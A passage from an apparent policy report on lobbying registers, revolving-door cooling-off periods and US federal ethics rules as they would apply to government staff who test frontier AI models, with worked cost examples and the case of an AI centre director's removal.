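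Canada, France, Finland and Ukraine appear to do better, meeting nearly 90% of the OECD's criteria for practice. But these criteria measure whether registers work and supervisors investigate, so a country could meet all of them while companies still got what they wanted.

### Do the records change decisions?

A register could change a decision if an official refuses a favour because she expects someone to notice the meeting, or if a journalist notices it and objects in time. Both effects depend on people reading the entries. The experiments on gifts and disclosure suggest caution, since telling clients about a gift did not reliably stop it from swaying the recipient.

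Chile's records have at least made it possible to look for influence. In a thesis, Lauria (2024) compared 2,422 meetings between interest groups and Chile's plant-health agency from 2015 to 2021 with 217 non-tariff measures that Chile notified in the same period. Non-tariff measures are trade restrictions other than customs duties, such as health requirements for imported fruit. Lauria rejected the hypothesis that links between the meetings and the measures pointed to protectionism.

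This could mean that the agency resisted pressure, that companies used channels the register doesn't cover, or that they wanted things other than protection from imports. All the meetings took place after the law came into force, so the comparison can't show whether the agency was easier to influence before then. Lauria's work is a good example of how researchers can use such records, but it is not an evaluation of the law.

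The evidence on access has a similar gap. The Ministerio Secretaría General de la Presidencia says the law has made it easier to speak with officials on equal terms. The hundreds of thousands of recorded meetings don't establish that, because there was no register before 2014 to compare them with.

The law also requires officials to treat people equally, but the registers don't show whether they do, because they leave out refused requests. The OECD reads the law to mean that an official need not meet anyone, but if she meets one group on a subject, she must accept requests from others on the same subject. Suppose an official accepts eight of an AI developer's ten meeting requests and two requests from a safety charity. The register would show the same ten meetings whether the charity had made two requests or twenty.

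Chile introduced its law in stages, which makes a stronger test possible. The law took effect for ministers three months after the government published detailed regulations, for agency heads after eight months and for mayors after twelve. A researcher could compare the contracts that agencies and municipalities awarded during the four months when the law covered agency heads but not mayors, though no one appears to have done so. If companies that relied on private contacts lost business at the agencies but not at the municipalities, that would be evidence that recording meetings had changed decisions. However, four months is a short time for such an effect to appear, and agencies and municipalities buy different things.

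Any study would have to separate undue influence from persuasion, and a count of changed decisions would include both. A deputy minister who softens a rule after meeting a developer may have done the developer a favour, or she may have learned that a test the rule required was impossible.

### The case for binding both sides

Officials are easier to regulate than lobbyists because a government knows who they are and can discipline them. Only officials can carry out some duties, such as giving equal access or looking for neglected opinions.

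But officials don't know everything about the lobbying aimed at them. The OECD points out that an official may not realise that a company paid for the research on her desk or organised the social media campaign against her bill. Only the company can reliably disclose its role. For this reason, Slovenia and Lithuania require disclosure from both officials and those who lobby them.

Rules for lobbyists and rules for officials can also help each other work. The US House of Representatives bars its members from taking gifts of any size from registered lobbyists and the companies that employ them. Members can follow that rule easily only if lobbyists have registered. Spain's parliament instead sets a threshold, treating gifts worth over €150 as attempts to influence members. A threshold that high would miss the cheap meals in DeJong and colleagues' study of doctors. Conversely, if officials refuse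 to meet unregistered lobbyists, companies have a strong reason to register.

Two records also make it possible to check for omissions. British regulators already do a limited version of this, comparing ministers' published meetings with the register of consultant lobbyists. With fuller records, an auditor could estimate how many meetings neither side had reported. If officials and companies leave out meetings independently of each other, the total is roughly

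**total meetings = officials' entries × companies' entries / entries that match**

Suppose officials in a ministry recorded 80 meetings with AI developers, the developers reported 70, and 56 meetings appeared in both lists. The formula gives a total of 100 meetings. The two lists together contain 94 different meetings, so about six are missing from both.

The estimate will be too low if both sides hide the same meetings, as they might with an embarrassing dinner. To match the entries, the auditor would also need meeting dates, which the Irish return doesn't have to include. Still, an official who omits a meeting takes a bigger risk if the company might report it.

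### Objections to the case

Much influence happens informally, and a duty to record meetings may move lobbying to dinners and private messages. Defining the duty by what people discuss rather than where they discuss it covers some of this informal contact. A proposal in Chile's Congress in 2020 would have required officials to record all communications they agreed to, including electronic ones. Nobody can monitor every private phone, so enforcement would depend on people reporting breaches. Each entry in Ireland's register has a button for reporting inaccurate information, and the OECD's interviewees in Chile thought protected reporting was the only effective way to uncover hidden lobbying.

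Formal procedures may also favour organised groups. A developer with a policy department can fill in forms and request meetings every week, while a small charity may not know which official to approach. Treating all requests equally does not help people who never make one. The OECD's duty to seek out neglected opinions is meant to correct this, but no one has measured whether it does.

Lighter duties for small organisations would help too. Chile's reform bill would create a special category for organisations and individuals with at least seven lobbying meetings in six months, and would let those with low incomes ask to leave it. Published records can also expose an imbalance. The Guardian needed British ministers' published meeting records to show that they met the technology sector far more often than child-safety campaigners.

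For AI testing, the most serious objection to these codes is that officials may avoid useful contact. A busy official can satisfy Chile's equal-treatment rule by meeting nobody. A tester who met nobody would lose the developer's help in interpreting her results. Chile's officials kept meeting people after 2014, but we can't tell from the records how many conversations they avoided.

Chile's exemption for information that officials request protects technical exchanges. At an AI institute, it would also keep most of the important contact off the lobbying register, because testers routinely ask developers for access and explanations. Developers could use those unregistered conversations to argue that a worrying result was harmless.

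In Chile, officials don't publish meetings that touch on national security but must report them once a year, in confidence, to the Comptroller General or another supervising authority. Testers could report technical discussions the same way to an auditor outside the institute. They could then question developers freely, and if a tester later joined one of those companies, the auditor could look up what the tester had discussed with it and when.

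## Do cooling-off periods work, and what do they cost?

Cooling-off periods reduce the number of former officials who register as lobbyists soon after leaving. There is less evidence that they make officials stricter in office, and there are some signs that they discourage some people from public service. The benefits and drawbacks both depend on what the rule forbids.

Suppose the engineer who tested a company's model leaves her institute and wants to work for that company. A contact ban would bar her from trying to influence her old colleagues on the company's behalf. A same-matter ban would bar her from working on any matter she had handled in government. An employment ban would bar her from joining the company until the cooling-off period ended. She would have to keep official secrets in every case.

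| Could she... | Contact ban | Same-matter ban | Employment ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Join the company the next day? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ask former colleagues to soften their report on the model she tested? | No | No | No, because she could not yet work for the company |
| Coach the company's staff before they meet those colleagues? | Yes | Yes, if the meeting is about something else | No |
| Help the company prepare the next model for testing? | Yes | Only if the next model counts as a new matter | No |
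| Join a consultancy that advises the company? | Yes | Yes, on other matters | Yes, unless the rule also covers advisers |

The same-matter ban is hard to apply to AI because developers replace their models quickly. If the rule covers one named model, a tester who leaves the institute to join the developer could start on that model's successor at once, although the institute would probably test both in much the same way. If the rule covers everything the company builds, it comes close to an employment ban for someone whose main skill is testing models.

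American federal law relies mostly on the mildest type. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Post-Employment, “Revolving Door,” Laws* (2012), the law generally restricts only lobbying and other representation of private employers before the government, with narrow exceptions for procurement officials and bank examiners. Much of the research therefore concerns contact bans and is a poor guide to the effects of an employment ban.

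### A ban that officials can avoid

Senior federal staff face a one-year ban on contacting their former agency. Seniority depends on base pay, and the threshold in 2021 was $172,400. An official paid slightly less could leave and immediately lobby her old agency on matters she hadn't been involved in.

Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao (2023), in *Closing the Revolving Door*, used this salary line to study officials who were still in government. An unusual cluster of salaries just below it would suggest that the ban mattered to them. They examined 21.9 million pay records from 2004 to 2021, one per employee per year. For each agency, they estimated how many people should fall into each $1,000 pay band, allowing for the clusters that form at the top of every pay grade. In 33 of the 166 agencies, including the SEC and several bank regulators, significantly more people than expected were just below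 the line.

The researchers estimated that 49% of staff in those 33 agencies respond to the prospect of a private job. They based this on the shortfall of employees paid above the salary threshold. For example, if they expected 100 people in the affected pay bands and the payroll showed 51, the other 49 had presumably held their pay down. Applying that share to a whole agency assumes that junior staff respond the same way as those near the threshold. Only 4.3% of the employees the researchers could track in these agencies were ever within $5,000 below the threshold, so the estimate certainly doesn't mean that half of all officials held their pay down.

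The official who gave up the most to stay below the pay threshold lost about $6,400 a year. That is 7.4% of average pay in these agencies, but under 4% of base pay for people near the threshold, who earn roughly twice the average.

People who had spent time just below the line had received nearly 30% more promotions than others with broadly similar pay, and their progress slowed as they approached it. This is evidence against the explanation that they were weak performers who couldn't win promotion. The SEC provides a further check because its staff were exempt from the ban until 2014, and a large cluster of salaries below the line appeared only after the exemption ended.

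The study's estimates changed between drafts. Drexel LeBow's *Closing the Revolving Door* (2023), which summarizes a version presented that April, gave 32% of staff and 5% of pay, in 13 agencies. The October version has the higher figures. *A Regulator's Career Option* (Charles-Cadogan, 2026) repeats these and lists the study as forthcoming in the *Journal of Finance*. The evidence that officials respond is therefore stronger than the evidence on how many do.

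Kalmenovitz and colleagues also derived a formula for the largest share of pay an official would give up to avoid the ban:

**share of pay given up = λ × θ × τ / (*r* − *μ*)**

Here λ is the yearly chance of a private job offer, and θ is how attractive private pay is compared with government pay. The ban eliminates a fraction τ of her later private earnings. She discounts the future at rate *r*, and her pay grows at a yearly rate *μ*.

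Suppose an official has a 10% chance of a private job offer each year and 27 working years left, so a one-year ban takes up 1/27 of her potential private career. If she discounts the future at 10% a year, her pay grows by 4% a year and private work is as attractive as her present job, she would give up about 6% of her pay to avoid the ban. If a frontier developer would pay her more than three times as much, as in the earlier invented example, she would give up about 21%. A ban that applied only above a salary threshold would be especially easy to avoid in AI, because staff would have so much to gain from keeping their pay below it.

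Congress had the same problem with its own staff. A 2007 law barred those earning at least 75% of a member's salary from lobbying their former employers for a year. Wirsching's *Sorting for K Street* found that staff then moved below the threshold. Those who moved were more likely to become lobbyists and earned more when they started, according to Poliscidata's summary of the research. An earlier study by Cain and Drutman, cited by Kalmenovitz and colleagues, found that fewer of the staff covered by the law became lobbyists, while demand grew for staff it didn't cover.

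### Does a ban make officials stricter?

The end of the SEC's exemption also let Kalmenovitz and colleagues test whether a ban changes decisions. They followed 609 enforcement lawyers whose pay was within $5,000 of the salary threshold between 2010 and 2017. Before the ban, lawyers above and below the threshold brought similar numbers of cases. Afterwards, those above it brought more cases than those below, including more contested cases and more fraud cases. The ban, which made private work less valuable, seems to have made these lawyers stricter.

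But the mix of lawyers earning above the pay threshold had also changed. The share of this group earning just below it rose from 64% before the ban to 94% after. The few who remained above it may never have planned to leave, and may already have been keener litigators. Kalmenovitz and colleagues accounted for each lawyer's length of service and office, but couldn't observe who planned to leave.

The result also seems to conflict with research by Duchin, Kalmenovitz and colleagues, which found that regulators who moved between government and business issued more enforcement actions. Both findings can be true if the regulators who move are unusually active but would be stricter still without the prospect of a private job.

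A comparison of whole agencies is weaker evidence. The 33 agencies where staff held their pay down had about 15% fewer paperwork regulations than the others, and each regulation took companies less time to follow. Agencies that supervise banks do very different work from the Social Security Administration, so the difference may have nothing to do with job prospects.

Kalmenovitz and colleagues simulated other policies. Doubling the ban to two years reduced leniency by only 0.5%, partly because staff could still avoid the ban by holding their pay down. Abolishing the ban increased leniency by 1.7%. Closer monitoring that doubled the expected penalty for leniency reduced leniency by 50.2%.

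That last figure depends on the simulation's assumption that the benefit of leniency rises in proportion to it, while the cost rises with its square. Under that assumption, an official who balances the two will cut her leniency roughly in half whenever the cost doubles, whatever agency she works for. The figure is therefore not good evidence that monitoring works a hundred times better than a longer ban. The sounder point is that staff can't dodge a check that applies to everyone the way they can dodge a threshold.

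Research on American bond officials comes closer to technical work. *Revolving Door Laws and Political Selection* (Fisman, Leder-Luis and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Brancaccio and Kang of states that restricted the jobs that officials who help issue municipal bonds could take after leaving. After the restrictions, the bonds became less complex, which suggests that the banks selling them had less influence over their design. This is among the best evidence that a cooling-off rule changed what officials did in office, although a simpler bond isn't always a better deal for the public.

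Electricity regulators changed less when American states introduced revolving-door laws for them. *What Do Revolving-Door Laws Do?* (Law and Long, 2012) uses the laws' different start dates to compare electricity prices before and after. Prices fell temporarily for industrial customers but did not change for commercial customers or households. Even a strict regulator must eventually let a utility recover its costs, so prices may be a poor measure of favouritism.

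### Fewer lobbyists, at least for a while

State legislators provide the clearest evidence on how cooling-off periods affect officials' later careers. By December 2025, forty states restricted what officials could do after leaving office. Fisman and colleagues compared legislators in states that had adopted such laws with those in states that adopted them later or never. The laws reduced the share who registered as lobbyists within a year of leaving by 3.9 percentage points, from 6.1%, a fall of 64%. The share who registered within two years fell by 5.4 points, from 9.4%.

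These declines come largely from the period when the law banned lobbying, so they mainly show that people obeyed it. Many may have started lobbying as soon as the ban ended. Strickland's *The Declining Value of Revolving-Door Lobbyists* (2020) found that longer cooling-off periods had little or no effect on how many former legislators became lobbyists. Both results can be true if a ban delays lobbying careers but extending it by a year does little to prevent them.

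Delay can still be useful because former officials' contacts lose value over time. In another study, which covered seven decades of lobbying by former legislators, Strickland found that these lobbyists' value depended on their former colleagues still being in office. A ban is therefore most effective where those colleagues also leave office quickly.

Some evidence suggests that former regulators are most useful to companies for about two years after they leave. *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies* found that firms were more likely to win government contracts after appointing a regulator who had left within that time. Emery and Faccio, who carried out the study, attributed this to the regulator's knowledge. In AI, knowledge of particular tests probably becomes outdated sooner, while personal loyalties may last longer. In Texas McCombs' *When Regulators Hire Industry Experts,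 Does That Sharpen Oversight — or Soften It?*, researchers who studied SEC staff recruited from industry warn that professional loyalties may outlast restrictions of one to two years.

A cooling-off period cannot undo favours that an official did for a future employer before leaving. Charles-Cadogan cites research by Katic and Kim in which firms that hired regulators got better regulatory outcomes mainly just before the move. An employment ban might discourage such favours by delaying the job that rewards them, but a contact ban leaves that reward largely intact if the company wants the official for something other than lobbying.

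### Advice that no register records

A former official can help a company influence the government without contacting her former agency. Kalmenovitz and colleagues give the example of a lawyer who leaves the SEC for a firm that defends companies against it. The one-year ban stops her from writing to SEC staff or attending meetings with them, but she can still advise colleagues who do, and speak to Congress or another agency about SEC business.

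A former model tester would be at least as useful to a developer behind the scenes. She could explain which results alarm her old team, how much time the team has for each test and which explanations it tends to accept. She could do this without stealing documents or contacting the institute, so a lobbying register would not record it.

Public Citizen's *Iowa, North Dakota and Maryland Lead the Way on Curbing the Revolving Door Between Government and Industry* reports that these three states forbid former officials from doing any paid "lobbying activity" during the cooling-off period, while the federal rule forbids only lobbying contacts. The wider ban can cover a former official who plans a campaign as a consultant and lets somebody else make the calls. It is harder to enforce, because an investigator has to find out what that person did inside the company.

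The research is also weaker because it misses unregistered advice. Fisman and colleagues identified lobbyists from official registrations, so a former legislator who became a "strategic adviser" instead would count as a success for the law. Kalmenovitz and colleagues found that only about 0.2% of people who left federal service became lobbyists. An AI developer is far more likely to hire a tester as an engineer or policy adviser than as a lobbyist, and a study of lobbying registers would miss that hire.

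### Who stays away, and who leaves early

A ban makes a public post less attractive to anyone who might later want a private one. Fisman and colleagues found that after states restricted legislators' later jobs, the average number of new candidates in a race fell by 0.14 from 0.92, or about 15%. The fall was steepest among independents and moderates. Their explanation is that people with strong political beliefs want office anyway, while others weigh it against what they could earn elsewhere.

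Something similar might happen at an AI institute, even though it doesn't hold elections. Under a strict ban, engineers who are already convinced that developers are reckless would probably still apply, and so might those who strongly want to help American or British companies win. But the institute could lose some of the people who join mainly because the work is interesting.

Evidence on how these rules affect officials' expertise is mixed. Law and Long (2011), in *Revolving Door Laws and State Public Utility Commissioners*, found that commissioners in states with revolving-door laws had less expertise, served shorter terms and were less likely to take private jobs afterwards. States with and without such laws may differ in other ways, so the laws may not have caused the difference in expertise. Fisman and colleagues found no clear effect on legislators' education, and they cite an Italian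 study in which restrictions made local politicians better educated. Many of the jobs restricted in Italy were in state-owned bodies, which may have been a fallback for politicians with few other prospects.

The effect on how long people stay is also unclear. Electricity commissioners in states with cooling-off laws left sooner, but state legislators stayed longer, with the share of incumbents seeking re-election rising by 3.7 percentage points from 78%. A ban gives people already in office a reason to postpone leaving, but people deciding whether to join may plan a shorter stay or decide against joining.

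A ban that begins only at a certain rank or salary can also lead people to leave before they reach it. Kalmenovitz and colleagues found that staff just below the federal threshold were more likely to leave government than comparable employees. Those who left were often strong performers who had turned down promotion, so the agency went without them in senior posts before losing them entirely.

De Chiara and Schwarz (2023), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, point out two further drawbacks of closing the revolving door. Regulators may accept lower pay because they expect a better-paid job later, so a government that removes that prospect may have to raise salaries. Society can also gain when a former official takes her knowledge to a company. A tester who spent two years finding dangerous weaknesses might prevent more harm by fixing them at the developer than by waiting out a cooling-off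 period.

### What the wait costs a researcher

The cost to an AI researcher depends on the gap between her two salaries and on what she can do while she waits. Suppose the government pays her $170,000 a year and the company offers $570,000, which keeps the $400,000 gap from the earlier invented example. A contact ban would cost her nothing if the company wanted her as an engineer. The table shows her losses under an employment ban, assuming the company would hire her afterwards on the same terms and she would stop working there on the same date with or without the ban.

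| While she waits | One-year ban | Two-year ban |
|---|---|---|
| She works at a university for $170,000 a year | $400,000 | $800,000 |
| The government keeps paying her full salary | $400,000 | $800,000 |
| The government pays her half her salary | $485,000 | $970,000 |
| She has no job and no pay | $570,000 | $1,140,000 |

If she could start a year late and still stay for the three years she had planned, she would lose much less. A one-year delay would cost her about $99,000 if she earned a university salary in the meantime and discounted future money at 10% a year. The higher figures apply if she expects unusually high AI salaries to last only a few years, or if she has a fixed retirement date.

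Shares can raise the cost further. Charles-Cadogan treats a regulator's hoped-for job as an option on the developer. The option is worth a share of the developer's value minus the pay she gives up, or zero if that is negative. The model is theoretical, but it highlights how much she could gain from joining early. Suppose the developer offers her shares worth $1 million and its value rises by half during a one-year ban. If she had joined at once, her shares would be worth $1.5 million. A new $1 million grant after the wait would leave her $500,000 worse off, on top of the lost salary.

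Recruits would do this calculation before applying. If an engineer thinks she has an even chance of later wanting a job at an AI developer, a one-year ban that would lose her $400,000 has an expected cost of $200,000. Spread over a two-year stint at the institute, that equals a pay cut of $100,000 a year, well over half her salary. Over ten years, it is only $20,000 a year. An employment ban therefore costs short-term staff the most per year worked, and an institute that wants recent experience of building frontier models may need many such people.

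### Paying people to wait

A government can soften an employment ban by paying the former official during it, as Germany does for ministers. Since 2015, its Federal Ministers Act has let the government bar a departing minister from a job that could harm the public interest, normally for up to a year and for up to 18 months in serious cases. For as long as the ban lasts, the state pays a transitional allowance equal to the full official salary for the first three months and half of it after that.

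On those terms, the engineer would receive about $106,000 during a one-year ban, reducing her loss from $570,000 to about $464,000. Paid leave covers basic expenses such as rent and groceries. Without it, a ban might be unfair to junior staff or open to legal challenge. It would do much less to persuade someone like her to give up a developer's salary, because most of her loss is the gap between public and private pay.

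Keeping ten former testers on paid leave at full salary for a year would cost the government $1.7 million, compared with $5.7 million to match the developer's pay offer. The institute would also have to pay their replacements. It could limit the cost by applying the ban only to people who had tested the hiring company's models, and by deducting anything they earned elsewhere from their leave pay.

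Taxpayers may reasonably ask why they should pay a former official's allowance during a cooling-off period that protects them from a developer's hiring. The developer could pay instead, but paying her directly would put her on its payroll during the months when the ban was meant to keep them apart. A fee paid to the government would avoid that, as long as she received the same allowance whether or not the developer still wanted to hire her.

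## What rules bind AI officials in the United States?

The United States has no ethics rules specific to people who test AI models. Staff at CAISI work under the same ethics laws as other federal employees. Those laws are strict about the shares an official owns but looser about her ties to a former employer. After she leaves government, she may do most of the work a developer would want from her.

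Suppose the engineer in the earlier examples spends four years at a privately held frontier developer. She leaves on 31 January 2027 with shares worth $2 million and starts at CAISI the next day. In June her manager asks her to test her old company's new model. Two years later she goes back to the company.

### Her shares

Section 208 of title 18 of the U.S. Code makes it a crime for an official to take part "personally and substantially" in a particular matter in which she knows she has a financial interest. Giving advice, making a recommendation and investigating all count as taking part, so an official who advises on a test report can break the law without signing it. The financial interests of her spouse, her minor children and any organisation that employs her count as her own.

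The test must also be able to affect her finances. According to *18 U.S.C. § 208*, an explainer by the Office of Government Ethics (OGE), which writes the detailed rules, there must be a "close causal link" between the government's work and the official's money. CAISSI cannot block a release, so a developer's lawyer could argue that no such link exists. But the Commerce Department, which houses CAISSI, ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to cut off foreign access to its two most advanced models, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*. A report of a dangerous weakness could plausibly lead to another such order, so a careful ethics officer would keep the engineer off the test.

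Section 208 lets OGE exempt interests too small to matter. OGE's main exemption for shares covers up to $15,000 of publicly traded stock when the matter involves named companies. A recruit from Google could therefore keep $10,000 of stock in Google's listed parent company without breaking section 208. Unlisted shares, such as the engineer's, don't qualify at any value.

A stock-market listing would bring small holdings within the exemption and give staff a market for their shares. Anthropic was still planning a listing in October 2026, according to *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026). Employees usually have to wait some months after a listing before they can sell.

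Until then the developer largely controls whether she can sell. The Next Web's *Anthropic named eight firms selling its shares illegally* reports that Anthropic, which investors valued at $965 billion, said sales of its stock through certain trading platforms were void. An employee there may have to wait for the company to arrange a sale or buy the shares back. If the developer makes an exception for her because she is entering government, OGE's rules generally keep her off its matters for two years when the payment exceeds $10,000 and falls outside the company's normal practice.

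She could avoid all this by leaving before she owned any shares. Axios' *Scoop: Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a public warning about AI, left after four months, before the six that staff must stay for their stock to vest. But few people who had worked at a lab for only four months would know enough about frontier models to be much use to CAISI.

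Selling shares can also produce a large tax bill. If an official paid almost nothing for hers, federal tax on a $2 million gain could reach 23.8%, or $476,000. The Office of Government Ethics can issue a certificate of divestiture, which lets her postpone the tax if she obtains it before selling and puts the money into government bonds or diversified funds. The certificate makes divestiture much easier for full-time recruits, but part-time special government employees cannot get one.

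If she cannot sell, she must recuse herself or ask for a waiver. To grant one, the official who appointed her must decide in writing, before she starts the work, that her interest is "not so substantial as to be deemed likely to affect the integrity" of her services. It would be hard to write that honestly about a $2 million stake held by someone on a government salary. Anyone may request a copy of the waiver, but the agency can black out confidential details, and section 208 doesn't require it to publish waivers that no one has requested.

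A breach can lead to a year in prison, or five years if it is wilful. Prosecutors seldom use the law. An August copy of *Acts affecting a personal financial interest*, from the federal case-tracking service TRAC, showed two prosecutions in fiscal 2026. The low number may reflect good advice from ethics offices as much as weak enforcement. Agencies must also run disclosure systems. In a review of the Commerce Department, OGE described these systems as a way to prevent conflicts as well as find them.

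### Her old employer

Suppose the engineer sells everything in March. Section 208 no longer bars her from working on the June test, but an impartiality regulation, 5 CFR 2635.502, does. In a letter to government watchdogs, Senator Warren and other lawmakers summarised the regulation as directing officials not to work on matters involving clients they had represented in the past year. It also covers former employers.

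Until 31 January 2028, she must stay out of any matter in which the developer is a party if a reasonable person who knew the facts would question her impartiality. Her agency can authorise her to take part anyway if its need for her outweighs that concern, and it may consider how hard it would be to reassign the work. CAISSI has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). In a team that small, often nobody else will be able to do the work. Breaking this regulation is not a crime, but she can lose her job for it.

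The regulation applies only when the matter involves specific parties, and AI testing does not fit that phrase perfectly. OGE's definition typically covers a proceeding that affects the parties' legal rights, or a distinct transaction between identified parties. A CAISI test does not decide anyone's legal rights, but it looks very much like a distinct transaction because the centre tests a named model under an agreement with a named company. The better reading is that a test counts as a matter involving specific parties, though no court appears to have ruled on it.

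Fewer of these rules apply to work on general standards. If she helps draft guidance on how every frontier developer should test for biological risks, no single company is a party, so neither the one-year regulation nor the main restriction on former officials applies. Section 208 still might, because it also covers decisions aimed at a small, identifiable group of companies.

| Her work at CAISSI | If she still owns the shares | In her first year, if she has sold them | Main restriction after she leaves |
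|---|---|---|---|
| Testing her old company's model | Barred without a waiver | Barred without authorisation | She may not lobby the government about that test for anyone |
| Testing a rival's model | Unclear; depends on how directly the result affects her shares | Normally allowed | The same, for the rival's test |
| Writing guidance for the few frontier developers | Probably barred without a waiver | Normally allowed | None on that guidance, unless she was senior |
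| Advising on AI policy for the whole economy | Normally allowed | Normally allowed | None on that policy, unless she was senior |

The third row matters more than it may seem, because a weak testing standard helps every developer for years, while a lenient report helps one developer with one model. An engineer who has sold her shares could draft a standard that her former employer lobbied for as soon as she joins the government.

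### The job offer

By 2028 she can test the developer's models freely. Early in 2029 a former manager writes to ask whether she would consider coming back.

Section 208 treats a company's financial interests as an official's own once she is negotiating with it for a job or has an arrangement to work there. OGE's regulations on seeking employment apply earlier, as soon as she sends the company her CV or responds to its approach with anything other than a refusal, including "Let's talk when I've finished this evaluation." She must then stop working on that company's models until she or the company ends the discussion, unless she gets permission to continue. The more senior officials who file public financial disclosures must also notify their ethics office within three business days of starting negotiations.

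The word "arrangement" matters in AI because a company could give an engineer a leave of absence and hold her job open while she works in government. Section 208 would then bar her from official work on the company's models for that entire time, even if she had sold all her shares in the company.

If an official's former company has promised her nothing, she may hope to return there without disclosing that hope. Tabakovic and Wollmann found that patent examiners were lenient towards firms they might one day approach, including many that never hired them. The American rules on job talks would not have covered most of that leniency.

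### Back at the developer

A government AI tester who accepts a company's job offer can start the next day. Section 207 of Title 18, listed in the U.S. Code's *Bribery, Graft, and Conflicts of Interest* (2012) under restrictions on former officials, mostly limits whom she may contact. She may never try to influence the government on the company's behalf about the specific tests she worked on. A similar two-year ban covers other people's tests that she supervised in her last year in government. Senior officials paid above a salary threshold also may not lobby their old agency about anything for a year, and some have kept their pay down to avoid this ban.

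As with any same-matter ban, the scope depends largely on whether the matter is the test of one model, which will soon be replaced, or something broader. If it is the agreement under which CAISI tests all the company's models, the ban could last as long as the agreement. CAISI could reduce the doubt by stating in writing, when it signs an agreement, which later tests it considers part of the same matter. That statement would not bind a court, but it would warn CAISI's staff.

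Section 207 places few limits on what she does behind the scenes, such as working on the next model or coaching the colleagues who deal with CAISI. She still may not disclose classified information or other secrets she has a duty to keep.

Section 207 even allows direct contact made solely to provide scientific or technological information, if the agency has acceptable procedures for receiving it. The exemption makes sense for a chemist explaining a laboratory result, but in AI testing, technical information is often the argument itself. A former tester who tells her old team that an alarming score came from a faulty test is supplying technical information and, quite possibly, trying to get a finding withdrawn. The word "solely" should exclude such an attempt, but her old team would have trouble telling whether she meant to inform them or persuade them.

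### Part-time advisers

A special government employee is someone the government expects to work no more than 130 days in a year. The category exists so that agencies can bring in experts who won't give up their careers. Section 208 applies in full to these employees, but officials can waive it more easily for some.

In 2025 White House lawyers gave David Sacks, a technology investor who led the White House's AI and cryptocurrency policy, two waivers from section 208, one for each subject. He had already sold a large part of the relevant holdings, and the lawyers granted the waivers partly because what remained was small compared with his total wealth. OGE's regulations allow that comparison, which can make a larger interest look less substantial than a smaller one. A $10 million stake is 1% of an investor's billion-dollar fortune, while $200,000 in shares might be half of what an engineer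 owns, yet the investor would gain fifty times as much from the same percentage rise in price.

Sacks left the post in March 2026 when his 130 nonconsecutive days of service ran out. *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that he became co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, whose members include Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. Section 208 has a more generous waiver for special government employees on advisory committees, under which the appointing official need only certify that the need for the person's services outweighs the potential conflict. The financial interest can be very substantial, as Zuckerberg's in AI is.

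This could make sense for a committee that only gives advice, since a government that wants to know Meta's views can reasonably ask its chief executive. But President Trump has commissioned a report on AI risks from this council, according to the Associated Press. Readers of that report will need to know which members had waivers and what they owned.

### Staff on someone else's payroll

Section 209 makes it a crime for anyone but the government to pay an ordinary federal official a salary for doing her government job, and for her to accept it. Reich, the philosopher whom Stanford lent to the institute, joined under one of the law's exceptions. He was on sabbatical, so he had a university post to return to, and he left partly because he had other plans for the rest of his sabbatical.

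The arrangement he described, in which Stanford paid him, fits the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, though he did not name the law. The act allows universities, state governments and certain non-profits to lend staff to federal agencies. Developers cannot use it because they are businesses. Borrowed staff remain subject to section 208, and because they still work for the lender, its financial interests count as theirs. If a university owned a stake in a developer, a professor it lent might have to stay away from tests of that developer's models. A professor who did not know about the stake would not violate section 208, which requires knowledge of the interest.

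Section 209 also exempts special government employees and people who serve without pay. By itself, it would not stop a developer from paying an engineer while she worked unpaid at CAISI, if CAISI had the authority to accept her. Section 208 would bar her from taking part in tests of her employer's models, but not from working alongside the people who ran them. Guest researchers who are not federal employees may not be covered by either law, in which case their conduct would be governed by whatever contract they sign.

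### The removal of Collin Burns

Collin Burns was a researcher at OpenAI and then Anthropic before the Commerce Department chose him to direct the centre, then called CAISI. He started on Monday 20 April 2026. The White House forced him out that Thursday, according to unnamed sources cited by the Washington Post and summarised in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026). Two people told the newspaper that officials were worried about his past at Anthropic, which was in a bitter dispute with the administration. One of them said some senior White House figures had not heard about the appointment in advance.

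The Commerce Department gave a milder account. An official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction. Mitchell (2026) writes in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* that Burns was still completing the paperwork for the job when the department instead picked Chris Fall, a scientist from the first Trump administration. Neither account mentions a finding by an ethics officer.

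Ethics law would have required much less of Burns than resignation. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Trump, said on social media that Burns had given up valuable Anthropic stock to take the post. If he gave up all of it, he had no shareholding that section 208 would cover. The impartiality regulation would have kept him out of Anthropic's tests and contracts until a year after he left the company, unless the department authorised him to take part. The head of NIST could have handled those matters in his place.

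Recusal would still have been a serious handicap. In April the centre had testing agreements with only two developers, one of them Anthropic. Anthropic's Mythos model, which the company had released to only about 40 organisations because of its hacking abilities, was among the most urgent subjects the centre faced. If the department wanted the centre's director to deal with Mythos personally, it had a legitimate reason to choose someone else.

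But the department knew where Burns had worked when it hired him, and the reported worry was about Anthropic's quarrel with the government. The Pentagon had declared the company a risk to its supply chain after Anthropic refused to allow unrestricted military use of its models. Conflict-of-interest law addresses the risk that an official might favour a company. Punishing a company's former staff because the administration dislikes the company serves a different purpose, even if the administration calls it a conflict of interest. Relations weren't uniformly hostile. Six days before Burns lost the job, the White House called a meeting with Anthropic's chief executive "productive and constructive", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026).

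Sacks kept some AI investments and received a waiver, while Burns reportedly gave his up and was out within the week. The contrast is uncomfortable, but it doesn't prove a double standard, because the two posts were different and the public evidence on Burns is thin. It does give other engineers a reason to hesitate before selling their shares to work in Washington. A written ruling from an ethics officer on what Burns could work on would have made it harder to pass off a political objection as an ethical one.

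### Who runs CAISSI now

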